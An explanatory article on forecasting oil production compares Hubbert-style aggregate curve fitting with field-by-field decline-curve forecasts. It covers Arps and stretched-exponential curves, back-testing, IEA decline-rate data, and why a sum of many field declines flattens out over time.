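# Forecasting a depleting resource field by field: decline curves, undiscovered fields and the gap from aggregate extrapolation

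## Two ways to forecast a resource that is running down

Oil, gas, coal and metal ores are finite resources. New oil still forms underground, but so slowly that the next few thousand years will add almost nothing to the stock. Output from a finite stock starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. Forecasters try to estimate the path in between, including how much a region will produce next year, in ten years, and in total before production stops.

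There are two main ways to do this from production records. In aggregate extrapolation, the forecaster fits one curve to a region's total production and extends it. In a bottom-up forecast, the forecaster projects each oil field separately, makes an allowance for fields that nobody has found yet, and sums the results. (Other methods exist. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, also reviews economic models and simulations of the whole business of exploration and extraction.)

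The two methods can give very different forecasts. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (Fiévet, Forró and colleagues, 2014) applies both to each country. Its bottom-up forecasts of the oil still to be produced by 2030 are 45% higher than the aggregate forecast for Norway and 66% higher for the UK.

### The life of an oil field

Oil sits in the pores of buried rock, in formations called reservoirs. A field is one or more reservoirs that a company develops and reports as a unit. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Production forecasts* (2026), a typical field's output rises quickly to a maximum, holds fairly steady for a period called the plateau, and then gradually declines. Fiévet and colleagues illustrate this pattern with Oseberg, a field in the Norwegian North Sea where the rise was short and the decline has been long. They find the same lopsided shape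 repeatedly in the records of other fields.

*The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that recent conventional projects took almost 20 years on average to go from exploration licence to first production. It takes about five years to find the field, eight to appraise and approve it, and six to build the platforms and pipelines. Most of a region's production over the next few years will therefore come from fields already discovered.

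The decline rate is the fraction by which a field's output falls each year. The IEA calculates an average of 5.6% a year for conventional oil after the peak, using the records of about 15,000 oil and gas fields. At that rate, output halves in about 12 years. The rate varies widely with field size. The very largest fields lose 2.7% a year and take about 25 years to halve their output, while small fields lose more than 11.6% a year and take under six. Output would fall faster if companies weren't already spending money to slow the decline by drilling extra wells or pumping in water to push the oil out.

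### What is left, and in what sense

Estimates of how much oil is left can differ and still be correct, because the industry counts oil in several categories. Reserves are the narrowest category, which Brandt defines as the volume that companies expect to extract from known deposits under current technical and market conditions. Reserves can therefore grow without anyone finding a new field, if the price rises or recovery methods improve.

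Undiscovered resources are the recoverable oil in fields that nobody has found, so estimates of them come from geology and statistics. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Resource accounts for the Norwegian shelf as per 31.12.2025* divides the remaining resources into reserves, contingent resources and undiscovered resources. Contingent resources are those that companies have found but have not committed to producing.

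Ultimately recoverable resources are everything that a field or region will ever produce, including what it has produced already. For a region, the sum runs:

ultimately recoverable resources = past production + reserves + future growth in the estimates for known fields + undiscovered resources

According to energy-pedia, an industry news service reporting on the directorate's 2026 resource report, the Norwegian shelf has produced about 9 billion standard cubic metres of oil equivalent. This unit puts oil and gas on one scale, and a standard cubic metre of oil is about 6.29 barrels. About 7 billion remain, and around half of that is undiscovered. The ultimately recoverable total is therefore about 16 billion, with more than a fifth of it in fields that are only inferred to exist.

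The crudest forecast divides reserves by annual production to get the number of years left. Brandt cites a 1909 calculation that oil would last 90 years at the output of the day, or 25 years if output kept growing. He considers the method of virtually no use, because production does not stay level for decades and then stop overnight, and because reserves include only what companies have found and delineated so far. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* illustrates the second problem with world figures from 1980 to 2016, when the number of "years left" rose by about half a year every year while production grew by more than half. A forecaster needs to estimate both the ultimate total and how production will change over time.

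### One curve for the whole region

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made the best-known attempt to supply that shape at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio in March 1956. American crude oil output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and no finite stock can support many such doublings. To project later output, Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, relied on the facts that the production rate starts and ends at zero, and that the area under the whole curve of production against time equals the total amount ever produced.

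Hubbert took the ultimate total for the United States to be 150 billion barrels and drew a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion, so six rectangles had to fit under the curve. Past production had filled a little more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak was still to come, but it could not be far off, because the remaining area also had to hold a long decline. Hubbert put the peak at about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels delayed it only to about 1970.

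American output did peak in 1970, and the forecast made Hubbert famous. The correct date came from the higher of the two totals, which Hubbert offered as an allowance for error. That curve put the peak too low, at 3 billion barrels a year according to *World peak oil production still years away*, in the Oil & Gas Journal, when the country actually produced 3.5 billion. Brandt lists several other forecasts from the same years with similar dates, including one that analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a month before Hubbert's.

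US production fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, then rose as new drilling technology opened up shale, and in 2018 it passed the 1970 peak. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, a hostile account, argues that this recovery refuted the theory. Hubbert's forecast for the world failed much sooner. He predicted that output would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world exceeded that rate in 1966.

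Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand, as Deming points out. The formula came afterwards. From 1959 Hubbert used the logistic equation, which the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst had devised for populations that outgrow their surroundings. In the lettering of Fiévet and colleagues it reads:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

Here P is cumulative production, all the oil the region has produced up to time t. The left-hand side, dP/dt, is the rate at which P grows, which is current output (in barrels a year, for example). K is the ultimately recoverable total, which biologists call the carrying capacity. The growth rate r is the yearly rate at which cumulative production would grow if there were no limit. Many authors instead write Q for cumulative production and P for annual output.

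As P grows, the first factor on the right raises output and the second, the bracket, lowers it. Early on, P is tiny compared with K, so the bracket is close to 1 and cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate r. The bracket is the fraction of the oil still in the ground, so it shrinks as production continues. When P reaches K, the bracket is zero and output stops. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* interprets cumulative production as a proxy for the size of the oil economy, with its rigs, pipelines and customers, and the bracket as the growing difficulty of extracting what is left. This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't derive the equation. Brandt notes that Hubbert gave no justification for choosing the logistic function in 1959.

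The equation implies that output peaks when exactly half the oil is gone. The right-hand side expands to rP − (r/K)P², a parabola in P that is zero at P = 0 and P = K. Its highest point is therefore midway, at P = K/2, where output is rK/4.

A region with K at 200 billion barrels and r at 6% a year reaches its peak output when it has produced 100 billion barrels. The peak is 3 billion barrels a year, which happens to match Hubbert's higher curve for the United States. When the region has produced 20 billion barrels, its output is 0.06 × 20 × 0.9, or 1.08 billion a year. When it has produced 180 billion, its output is 0.06 × 180 × 0.1, which is also 1.08 billion. The decline is a mirror image of the rise because output depends only on how much has been produced and how much is left, and swapping the two amounts doesn't change it.

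So far K has been an input, something a geologist supplies. Hubbert later found a way to read it off the production record. Divide both sides of the equation by P:

(dP/dt)/P = r − (r/K)P

This is the equation of a straight line. For each year, the forecaster divides that year's output by cumulative production to date and plots the ratio against cumulative production. If cumulative production follows a logistic curve, the points fall along a downward-sloping line. The line meets the vertical axis at r, where P is zero, and the horizontal axis at K, where output has stopped. Points from the first years tend to scatter because cumulative production is still small, so in practice the line depends on the later ones.

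*A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* applies this method to world production from 1965 to 2016. The points lie fairly close to a line (the correlation is −0.91), which gives r as 7.0% a year and K as 1,740 billion barrels. Fitting the S-shaped curve of cumulative production directly to the same data gives 6.2% and 1,922 billion. The two estimates of K differ by about five years of world output, and both seem much too low, even though the points lie close to a line. The world had produced 1,423 billion barrels by 2016 and had proven reserves of another 1,707 billion, so if those reserve figures are roughly right, the true total is above 3,100 billion. The second fit also places the world peak in 2001, at just under 30 billion barrels a year, but the world produced 35 billion in 2016 and output was still trending upward.

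There is also some reason to doubt the curve's symmetry. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* says that a single field's production curve is generally asymmetrical, as Oseberg's is, and that the simple Hubbert curve suits only special cases, such as a region with many fields. There, many lopsided curves with different starting dates may add up to something close to a bell curve.

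### Building the total from its fields

A bottom-up forecast doesn't assume a shape for total production. Brandt describes an idealised example by Michael Smith of the consultancy EnergyFiles, in which explorers find about 40 offshore fields in order of size. Each field starts producing two or three years after its discovery, holds a short plateau and then declines. Adding up their output produces a smooth bell curve without assuming one. Actual UK offshore production is less smooth, because explorers did not find the fields strictly in order of size and because disruptions reduced production. Field-by-field addition can reproduce these irregularities, which a single symmetrical curve can't.

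The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and forecasters have carried it out in many ways. The version in Fiévet and colleagues has four steps:

1. Project the known fields. For each field already in decline, the forecaster fits a decline curve, a formula for how output falls after the peak or plateau, and extends it. The earlier part of the field's life can be ignored, which is fortunate, since rises and plateaus come in too many forms to model. Fields that have not begun to decline offer nothing to fit, and the study treats them as if they were new discoveries.
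2. Estimate what remains to be found. Explorers tend to come across big fields early, so the order in which past discoveries arrived holds information about how many fields of each size are left. The study works with two size classes, which it calls dwarfs and giants, and divides them at 50 million barrels produced. (Elsewhere a giant usually means at least 500 million recoverable barrels.)
3. Simulate the production of those later fields. Each one needs a starting date, a size and a production profile. The study draws the size at random from a distribution fitted to known fields of the same class, and takes the average profile of those fields, scaled up or down to the size drawn.
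4. Add everything, with its uncertainty. Nobody knows how many fields are left, so the computer draws a possible number according to its probability, works out the production that would follow, and starts again with another draw. This is Monte Carlo simulation. The average of the draws is the forecast for the later fields, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The projections of known fields go on top, with errors of their own, which the authors measure by back-tests: they cut a field's record off at a past date, project from there, and compare the projection with what the field went on to produce.

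Bottom-up modelling takes far more data and many more decisions than fitting one curve. Brandt thinks bottom-up models hold the most promise in principle for accurate forecasts, especially over the short to medium term, but is critical of the literature on them. Most of the models rely on private databases and the modeller's judgement, so outsiders cannot check or repeat the work. However, the governments of Norway and the UK publish production figures field by field, so anyone can at least start from the same numbers as Fiévet and colleagues.

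### From online games to oil fields

Fiévet and colleagues trace their oil study to a master's thesis that Marc Del Degan wrote in 2012 at ETH Zurich, where they worked, and trace the thesis to a method that three of them had developed to value Zynga. Zynga made games such as Farmville, which people played on Facebook, and it went public in December 2011 at about 7 billion dollars. To find out what the company was really worth, Forró, Cauwels and Sornette (2012), in *When games meet reality*, needed to forecast how many people would play its games.

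Two of the three researchers had already valued Facebook and Groupon by fitting a logistic curve to the number of registered users. This was aggregate extrapolation, applied to users instead of barrels of oil, and it suited those companies because people seldom unregister, so the count hardly ever falls. It didn't suit Zynga, whose players needed no registration beyond a Facebook account. The only usable measure was the number of people playing on a given day, which fell as well as rose. That number was also a sum over more than 60 games, each with its own history. Forró and colleagues therefore modelled the top 20 games one by one, which covered more than 98% of recent players.

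In this analogy the company is the country, each game is a field, and the number of daily players is the number of barrels produced per day. A typical game gained players quickly and then lost them slowly, much as a field's output rises and declines, so a decay formula extended each game's observed record. Zynga's future revenue also depended on games it had not yet launched, just as a country's later output depends on undiscovered fields. To include them, the simulation drew a random waiting time until the next launch, picked one of the top 20 games at random, and gave the new game the same history of player numbers. It repeated this over 20 simulated years and added up the players of all the games. A thousand such runs, combined with estimates of revenue per player, gave a value of 3.4 billion dollars in the base case, about half the price at which the company had gone public.

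The analogy between games and oil fields does not hold for new arrivals. Forró and colleagues assumed that Zynga would keep launching games at a constant average rate, which is reasonable, at least for a while, for a company that can always invent another game. A country has a finite number of oil fields. Fiévet and colleagues describe their treatment of discoveries as the same approach, but they had to make the discovery rate fall towards zero as fewer fields remained to be found, and differ between large and small fields. To get such a rate, they returned to the logistic equation and fitted it to the number of fields found instead of the number of barrels produced.

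## Projecting a field that is already in decline

According to the IEA, about 80% of the oil produced worldwide in 2024 came from fields past their peak. A bottom-up forecast therefore depends heavily on how well the forecaster extrapolates declining production. Petroleum engineers have done this since the early twentieth century, and many still use the formulas in Arps (1945), *Analysis of Decline Curves*.

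Arps wrote when decline-curve extrapolation was coming back into use. For years, production limits had held most wells at steady rates, which left no decline to extrapolate. Wartime demand was ending the limits, and more and more wells were again producing at capacity. A decline curve describes a field only while it produces at capacity, so a field under an OPEC quota needs separate treatment.

### The Arps curves

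Let q be a field's output at time t, and let qᵢ be its output when the decline begins. D is the decline rate at time t. (A continuous rate of 10% lowers output by 9.5% over a full year, because the loss applies to a shrinking amount.) Arps classified decline curves by their "loss ratio", which is output divided by the speed at which output is falling, or 1/D. The whole family follows from one assumption, that this ratio grows by a constant amount b each year:

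1/D = 1/Dᵢ + bt

Here Dᵢ is the decline rate at the start. Solving for output gives

q = qᵢ / (1 + bDᵢt)^(1/b)

If b is zero, the decline rate is constant and the formula reduces to exponential decline, q = qᵢe^(−Dᵢt). If b is 1, the result is harmonic decline, q = qᵢ/(1 + Dᵢt), in which the decline rate falls in proportion to output. Values between zero and 1 give hyperbolic decline.

The area under each curve is the oil produced since the decline began, Q:

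- exponential: Q = (qᵢ − q)/Dᵢ
- hyperbolic: Q = qᵢ/((1 − b)Dᵢ) × [1 − (q/qᵢ)^(1−b)]
- harmonic: Q = (qᵢ/Dᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/q)

Suppose three fields start from the same output with an initial decline rate of 10% a year. The last two columns measure production in years of initial output.

| Curve | Output after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Produced in 30 years | Produced in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
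| Exponential (b = 0) | 74% | 37% | 5% | 9.5 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic (b = 0.5) | 76% | 44% | 16% | 12.0 | 20 |
| Harmonic (b = 1) | 77% | 50% | 25% | 13.9 | no limit |

Under harmonic decline, a field's projected total output grows without limit, which is impossible for a real field. Engineers therefore stop the calculation at an economic limit, the rate of output below which running the field costs more than the oil is worth.

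After three years, the three fields are almost indistinguishable. Fetkovich (1980), in *Decline Curve Analysis Using Type Curves*, found that all the Arps curves coincide until Dᵢt reaches about 0.3, so any shorter record looks exponential whatever the true value of b. He fitted one of Arps's own examples, a well that seemed to be declining exponentially, equally well with an exponential curve (b = 0) and a harmonic curve (b = 1). Down to an economic limit of 20 barrels a month, the exponential curve gives the well a total life of 285 months (about 24 years), and the harmonic curve gives it 1,480 months (about 123 years). A least-squares program would return a single value of b, but that value could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

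### Why the decline rate changes

When the record can't settle the value of b, knowledge of the reservoir can help. Oil flows into a well because the pressure in the reservoir is higher than the pressure in the well. In the simplest case the oil has no free gas in it, and the reservoir pressure falls in proportion to the oil removed. Output is proportional to pressure, so it falls in proportion too:

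q = qᵢ(1 − Q/R)

R is the amount the reservoir would yield by the time its pressure reached zero. The bracket is the fraction of that oil still to be produced. It also appears in the logistic equation, but there it is multiplied by a growth factor. Each barrel produced lowers output by the same amount, so the decline is exponential, at a rate of qᵢ/R. A field that starts at 10 million barrels a year and can yield 100 million will decline at 10% a year.

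Many reservoirs are less simple. In a solution-gas drive, falling pressure lets dissolved gas bubble out of the oil. The expanding gas pushes oil towards the well, but the flow also becomes more sensitive to pressure. In one version of Fetkovich's rate equation, output varies with the cube of the pressure. Output then drops sharply while much of the oil is still in place, and the low rate drains the remainder slowly, so the decline rate keeps falling. If pressure still falls in proportion to the oil removed, b is 2/3. If the square of the pressure falls in proportion instead, b is 1/3. Fetkovich gives 0.5 for oil that drains under gravity with a free surface. He acknowledged that the rate equation behind these values had not been checked against field results, but the values lie near the range that Arps found in old American records, where more than 90% of the b values were between 0 and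 0.5.

In the solution-gas formula, harmonic decline (b = 1) is the limiting case, reached only if the flow becomes infinitely sensitive to pressure. Values above 1 occur in practice, mostly early in a well's life, before the drop in pressure has reached the edges of the reservoir. PetroWiki, a reference site of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, associates them with this "transient" flow. The transient phase matters most in shale, where oil moves so slowly through the rock that each well drains only a small volume around it. Engineers generally model such wells with a hyperbolic curve followed by an exponential one.

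A field's decline can also depart from an exponential because its parts decline at different rates. At the East Side Coalinga field in California, a continuous layer of shale separates two oil sands. Fetkovich split the field's output into two exponentials, one declining at 20% a year and the other at 53.5%. The faster one accounts for most of the early decline but shrinks as a share of output, so the field's overall decline rate falls towards 20%. A single hyperbolic curve with b = 0.2 fits nearly all the same points. Fetkovich preferred the two-layer model because it matched the geology, but did not claim that the data ruled out other interpretations.

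Evidence from the North Sea also counts against the plain exponential. *Decline rates and depletion rates*, a review by Miller, Sorrell and Speirs (2009) for the UK Energy Research Centre, describes the exponential as the most widely used curve, largely because it is simple, and warns that it can underestimate production late in a field's life. The review reports a 2005 comparison by Kemp and Kasim, who fitted three formulas to 235 UK fields. An S-shaped logistic decline fitted best in 67% of the fields, a straight line in 27% and an exponential in under 6%. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, which tends to favour formulas with more adjustable constants. The logistic had the most, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the straight line also fitted best in far more fields than the exponential.

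### The stretched exponential

Fiévet and colleagues used a different formula, the stretched exponential:

f(t) = f₀ exp(−(t/τ)^β)

Here f₀ is output at the start of the decline, t is the time since then, τ sets the time scale and β sets the shape. With β = 1 the formula is a plain exponential with a decline rate of 1/τ. For other values the decline rate changes over time:

D = (β/τ)(t/τ)^(β−1)

The decline rate falls as the field ages if β is below 1, producing a long tail, and rises if β is above 1. An Arps curve with b between 0 and 1 cannot reproduce a rising decline rate.

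For Oseberg, the fit gives β = 0.66 and τ = 55 months. (The paper prints τ with a minus sign, evidently a misprint.) After one year, output is 69% of its starting level and falling at about 24% a year. After ten years, it is 19% of its starting level and falling at about 11% a year. A plain exponential with the same τ would decline at 22% a year throughout, leaving 11% of the starting output after ten years. After twenty years it would leave 1.3%, compared with 7% for the stretched curve.

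The total production after the peak is

f₀ × τ × Γ(1 + 1/β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For β = 1 it equals 1, so the plain exponential yields 55 months of initial production. For β = 0.66 it equals about 1.34, and the total rises to about 74 months. The comparison shows the effect of β alone. Someone who fitted a plain exponential to Oseberg's record would arrive at a different τ, and the gap between the two totals would probably be smaller.

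Fiévet and colleagues justify the formula mostly by its flexibility. It can take many shapes, with a power law as a limiting case, and they show that it follows Oseberg's decline closely. They do not derive it from reservoir physics, but it does have a loose physical interpretation. A stretched exponential with β below 1 is a mixture of plain exponentials with many different time scales, which is roughly what a field with many unequal layers and compartments would produce. Total forecast production is also finite for any positive β, so unlike a harmonic forecast, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary stopping point. Petroleum engineers use the same formula for shale. *Application of machine learning in predicting oil rate decline for Bakken shale* (Bhattacharyya and Vyas, 2022) applies it to wells in Montana.

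### Sorting the fields

A decline formula is useful only if the field declines in an orderly way. Fiévet and colleagues fitted every field with an automated algorithm, then inspected the results by eye and sorted the fields into regular, irregular and new. Regular fields follow a smooth decline. Irregular fields are in decline but don't follow the curve. New fields have not started to decline, and the study simulates them along with future discoveries.

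As of January 2014, regular fields made up 85% of Norway's fields and 87% of the UK's. They had produced 94% of Norway's oil but only 71% of the UK's. The 13% of UK fields that the curve could not project had supplied the other 29% of the country's oil, so they were larger than average.

For an irregular field, the study sets the time scale τ to the average for the regular fields, then chooses β so that the field's lifetime production matches the official estimate of its ultimately recoverable resources, where one exists. A higher estimate generally leads to a lower β and a longer tail. This method is reasonable, but it takes the field's total production from the official estimate and uses the curve only to spread that production over time. The UK forecast relies on this method more than the Norwegian one does.

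Sorting fields by eye also brings in some hindsight, because a forecaster in 2000 could not have known which smoothly declining fields would turn irregular by 2014. Errors measured on the fields that still looked regular in 2014 may therefore be smaller than those a forecaster would have made in 2000.

### Testing the curve against the field's own past

In each field's back-tests, Fiévet and colleagues cut the record off at some past month T and refit the curve. The relative error compares the production that the curve predicts from T to the present with the actual amount:

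e(T) = (forecast − actual)/forecast

They repeat the test for every month since the decline began, take the average error ē, and use it to correct the current projection:

p(t) = (1 − ē) f(t)

If the curve has overestimated later production by 10% on average, the correction lowers the new forecast by 10%. The standard deviation of the errors gives the uncertainty band around the field's forecast.

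The relative error e is the error divided by the forecast, although most people would divide by the actual outcome. Dividing by the forecast makes the correction simple, because the forecast multiplied by 1 − e equals what the field produced. It also makes the percentages easy to misread. An error of +70% means the field produced only 30% of the forecast, while −70% means it produced 1.7 times the forecast.

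Oseberg had both. With the data cut off in 1999, the forecast of production up to 2014 was as much as 70% too high on this measure, or more than three times the actual amount. With a 2002 cutoff, the error was just as large in the other direction. For cutoffs from 2004 onward, it has stayed below 20%. The margins of error on the fitted parameters don't reflect this instability. They are within 0.01 for β and a month for τ, and changing both by that much changes total production after the peak by less than 4%. Those margins describe how well the curve fits the existing data, assuming that the formula is right and the field goes on behaving as before.

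The correction works well for a field whose curve is consistently too high or too low, and Fiévet and colleagues say the errors are often fairly constant. It does little for an unstable fit, because errors of +70% and −70%, for example, would average to zero and leave both forecasts uncorrected.

Monthly back-tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Two fits made a month apart use almost the same data to predict almost the same months, so their errors are nearly identical. Ten years of decline allow about 120 monthly back-tests but only two five-year forecasts that don't overlap. The average error and its standard deviation are therefore much less certain than they would be with 120 independent tests.

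Later tests are also easier because they have less future to predict. A cut-off in 2004 leaves ten years to forecast, while a cut-off in 2012 leaves two, and the authors acknowledge that the error tends to zero as the cut-off approaches the present. The average mixes all these horizons but is used to correct a 16-year forecast, from 2014 to 2030. Of the tests reported for Oseberg, the one closest to that length starts in 1999, and its forecast was wrong by a factor of three. That overstates the error to expect from the 2014 fit, which had 15 more years of data behind it, but the short recent tests understate it.

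### How fast fields decline

A forecaster can also check a fitted curve against how other fields have declined. The IEA's 2025 study began with about 6,500 oil fields and 8,200 gas fields that were past their peak and had good records, and its oil decline rates come from 1,650 of the largest. For each field, the IEA calculated the constant yearly rate of decline that would take output from its peak to its latest or final level. It then averaged these rates, weighting each field by the oil it had produced. It also divided the decline into three phases, separated by the points where output last fell below 85% and 50% of the peak.

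| Conventional oil fields | Peak to 85% | 85% to 50% | Below 50% | Whole decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supergiant (over 5 billion barrels) | 1.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| Giant (500 million to 5 billion) | 5.4% | 10.0% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Large (100 to 500 million) | 10.1% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Small (under 100 million) | 14.0% | 18.6% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| Deep offshore | 10.2% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
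| Shallow offshore | 8.0% | 12.6% | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Onshore | 3.6% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Europe | 8.1% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| All fields | 5.0% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 5.6% |

(The last column can be lower than all three phases because a field spends more years in its slow phases than in its fast ones.)

Large fields decline slowly partly because they tend to have higher natural pressure and repay investment better. Companies also often develop them one zone at a time, so new zones make up for declining ones. Offshore fields tend to decline faster because companies drill fewer wells and produce from them at high rates to recover their costs quickly. Repairing an offshore well often requires bringing in a rig, which may cost more than the extra oil is worth. Europe's high decline rate reflects the large share of its fields that are offshore.

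In most rows the decline speeds up after the first phase and slows down in the last, but for supergiants it steepens from each phase to the next. Hyperbolic curves, harmonic curves and stretched exponentials with β below 1 can only represent a decline that slows down. The forecaster therefore has to start the fit after the plateau has properly ended, and starting even a few years too early will distort the result.

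Smaller fields also declined faster in the UK. Miller and colleagues put the average decline of 77 UK fields that had peaked by 1996 at about 12.5% a year. The six fields that peaked between 1976 and 1980 averaged 874 million barrels and declined at about 8% a year. Those that peaked between 1991 and 2005 averaged under 90 million barrels and declined at about 20% a year at first, then noticeably more slowly after four years. Because the later fields were both smaller and newer, Miller and colleagues note that the data can't separate the effect of size from that of being newer. Companies may have planned the newer fields for faster production.

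All of these are observed rates, so they already include the effect of company investment. The IEA also estimates a natural decline rate, which is how fast output would fall if companies kept paying the running costs but made no further capital investment. Almost no field has ever been run this way, so the IEA estimates the rate indirectly for each region. It divides the money invested in existing fields by the typical cost of developing a barrel, converts the result into extra production, and subtracts that from actual output. For conventional oil past its peak, this gives a natural decline rate of about 8.5% a year, compared with the observed 5.6%. After ten years, a group of fields declining at the observed rate would produce 56% of its starting output, compared with 41% at the natural rate.

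A curve fitted to a field's production record extrapolates the effects of past investment as well as geology. If companies cut investment, production will probably fall below the curve, even if the engineers understood the reservoir perfectly.

### When a company redevelops the field

Large investments can raise a declining field's output well above its projected curve. The Weyburn field in Saskatchewan peaked at 44,000 barrels a day in 1966, then declined by about 6% a year until the mid-1980s. Extending that decline gives about 3,700 barrels a day for 2006, but actual output was 30,000, eight times as much. The operators had drilled new wells between the old ones, which raised production to a second peak in 1996, and from 2001 they injected carbon dioxide to loosen oil that the earlier methods had left behind. Takula, off the coast of Angola, first peaked at 120,000 barrels a day in 1987,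 but water injection in the early 1990s raised its output to 170,000.

Production can also fall faster than a field's early decline suggests. Brent, one of the UK's largest fields, declined slowly at first but lost an average of 23% a year from 1993 to 2006. Miller and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted its decline very poorly. Accidents also affect production records. After the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, the Piper field stopped producing for some years, and safety work interrupted production elsewhere in the UK sector.

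Raising a field's output doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of oil it yields. At Forties, another giant UK field, a recovery programme that began in 1986 raised production for a while. Gowdy and Roxana, whose 2007 analysis Miller and colleagues cite, plotted the field's output against its cumulative production, which gives a straight line if the decline is exponential. The points rose above the line and then returned to it, which suggests that the programme sped up extraction without adding much to the total. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for other fields, and Weyburn looks like a counterexample.

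The decline rate after work on a well can help distinguish additional oil from faster production, as Fetkovich showed with a single well. A curve fitted to the early record implied that the well would yield about 686,000 barrels in total. It had produced 223,500, leaving about 462,000, when engineers fractured the rock around it and output jumped. If the treatment had only sped up production, the higher flow would have drained the same 462,000 barrels at an initial decline rate of 1.6% a month. If the recoverable oil had grown in proportion to the flow, the rate would have stayed at its original 0.6%. The new record gave 1.1%, which implied that about 660,000 barrels remained, a gain of nearly 200,000.

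Fetkovich could make this estimate only because the well had started to decline again. A forecaster in 2014 had no such record for work that companies would do in 2020. The correction of Fiévet and colleagues partly allows for such work. If past redevelopment made a field produce more than the earlier fits predicted, the average error is negative and the correction raises the new forecast. This helps if companies keep finding similar improvements, but it overstates future production if they have already made the best ones.

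## Why the sum of many declines differs from a curve fitted to the total

Adding up the projections for individual fields gives a forecast for all existing production. In the Norway and UK study, this sum is already larger than the extrapolation of total output, before the simulation adds any later discoveries. Fiévet and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for the gap between their forecasts and the aggregate ones; the other is that the aggregate curve captures the discovery of small fields poorly. They say the aggregate curve falls too fast and misses the long tails of individual fields. Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen and when the error should go the other way.

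### The decline rate of a total

Suppose that field i produces qᵢ barrels a year and declines at the rate Dᵢ. Total output is q. The region loses D₁q₁ + D₂q₂ + … each year, so the total declines at the rate

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

where wᵢ = qᵢ/q is field i's share of output. In other words, the total's decline rate is the average of the fields' rates, weighted by output.

Now suppose that every field declines exponentially, so each Dᵢ is constant. The average still changes, because the shares do. A field that declines faster than the total loses share, and a field that declines more slowly gains it:

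dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(D − Dᵢ)

Multiplying each change in share by the field's decline rate and adding up gives the change in the average:

dD/dt = D² − (w₁D₁² + w₂D₂² + …) = −V

V is the variance of the fields' decline rates, again weighted by output. A variance can't be negative, so the total's decline rate must fall unless all the fields decline at the same rate. In the long run, the total's decline rate approaches that of the slowest-declining field. A sum of exponentials with different decline rates is therefore never an exponential, and an exponential fitted to its early years will eventually underestimate output.

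### An example with two fields

For example, two fields might each start at 100 units a year, with one declining continuously at 5% a year and the other at 20%. A forecaster who sees only the total and fits an exponential through its values at years 0 and 5 gets a constant decline rate of 11.1% a year.

| Year | Slow field | Fast field | Total | Total's decline rate | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
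| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | 12.5% | 200.0 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 36.8 | 114.7 | 9.8% | 114.7 |
| 10 | 60.7 | 13.5 | 74.2 | 7.7% | 65.7 |
| 15 | 47.2 | 5.0 | 52.2 | 6.4% | 37.7 |
| 20 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 38.6 | 5.7% | 21.6 |

From year 5 to year 20, the exponential predicts 836 units, while the fields produce 997, or 19% more. The error grows with the horizon, and by year 20 the fields are producing 79% more per year than forecast, almost all of it from the slow field.

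If the forecaster repeats the exercise every five years, the estimate of the two fields' lifetime production keeps rising, even though nothing has changed in the fields and nobody has found more oil. The exponential through years 0 and 5 implies 1,798 units, the one through years 5 and 10 implies 2,075, and the one through years 10 and 15 implies 2,275. The true total is 2,500.

*Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* (Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) describes a similar pattern in Hubbert's later work on discoveries. In 1967 Hubbert plotted the oil found per foot of exploratory drilling in the United States and fitted a declining exponential, which implied that the country would ultimately yield about 170 billion barrels. A decade later DeVerle Harris applied Hubbert's method to shortened versions of the same record and found that the estimate rose as more drilling was included.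 Harris also showed with a numerical example that even if discoveries declined exponentially in each region, the national total generally wouldn't, because companies explored the regions at different times and found oil at different depths. Changes in technology and drilling incentives also affected the record, so the rising estimates can't be attributed to the averaging effect alone.

### When the total is exactly hyperbolic

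The Arps constant b measures how much 1/D grows each year. For a sum of exponential fields, it follows from the variance result that

b = V/D²

When every field declines exponentially, the decline exponent b of their combined production is found by dividing the standard deviation of their decline rates by the mean and squaring the result. The total can therefore have a b well above zero even though each field has a b of zero. Fetkovich's two oil sands at East Side Coalinga showed the same effect within a single field.

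In the two-field example, b is 0.36 at the start, rises to 0.56 in year 9 and then falls towards zero as the slow field comes to dominate the total. An Arps curve has a constant b, so it can only approximate this total. The match is exact only when the decline rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities described by a mean and a shape parameter k. A low k means a wide spread with many very slow fields, and a high k means the rates cluster around the mean.

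Let g(λ) be the share of initial output that comes from fields declining at the rate λ. After t years, the output of those fields has shrunk by the factor e^(−λt), so the total is

q(t) = q(0) ∫ g(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

If g is a gamma distribution with mean D(0) and shape k, the integral works out to

q(t) = q(0) / (1 + D(0)t/k)^k

which is the Arps hyperbolic curve with b = 1/k. A shape of 2 gives b = 0.5, and a shape of 1 gives harmonic decline. The reason b stays constant is that the factor e^(−λt) turns one gamma distribution into another with the same shape and a lower mean. The average decline rate falls, but the spread stays the same relative to it.

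The same mathematics applies to equipment failures. If each component in a mixed batch has its own constant risk of failing, the failure rate of the survivors falls over time, because the worst components tend to fail first.

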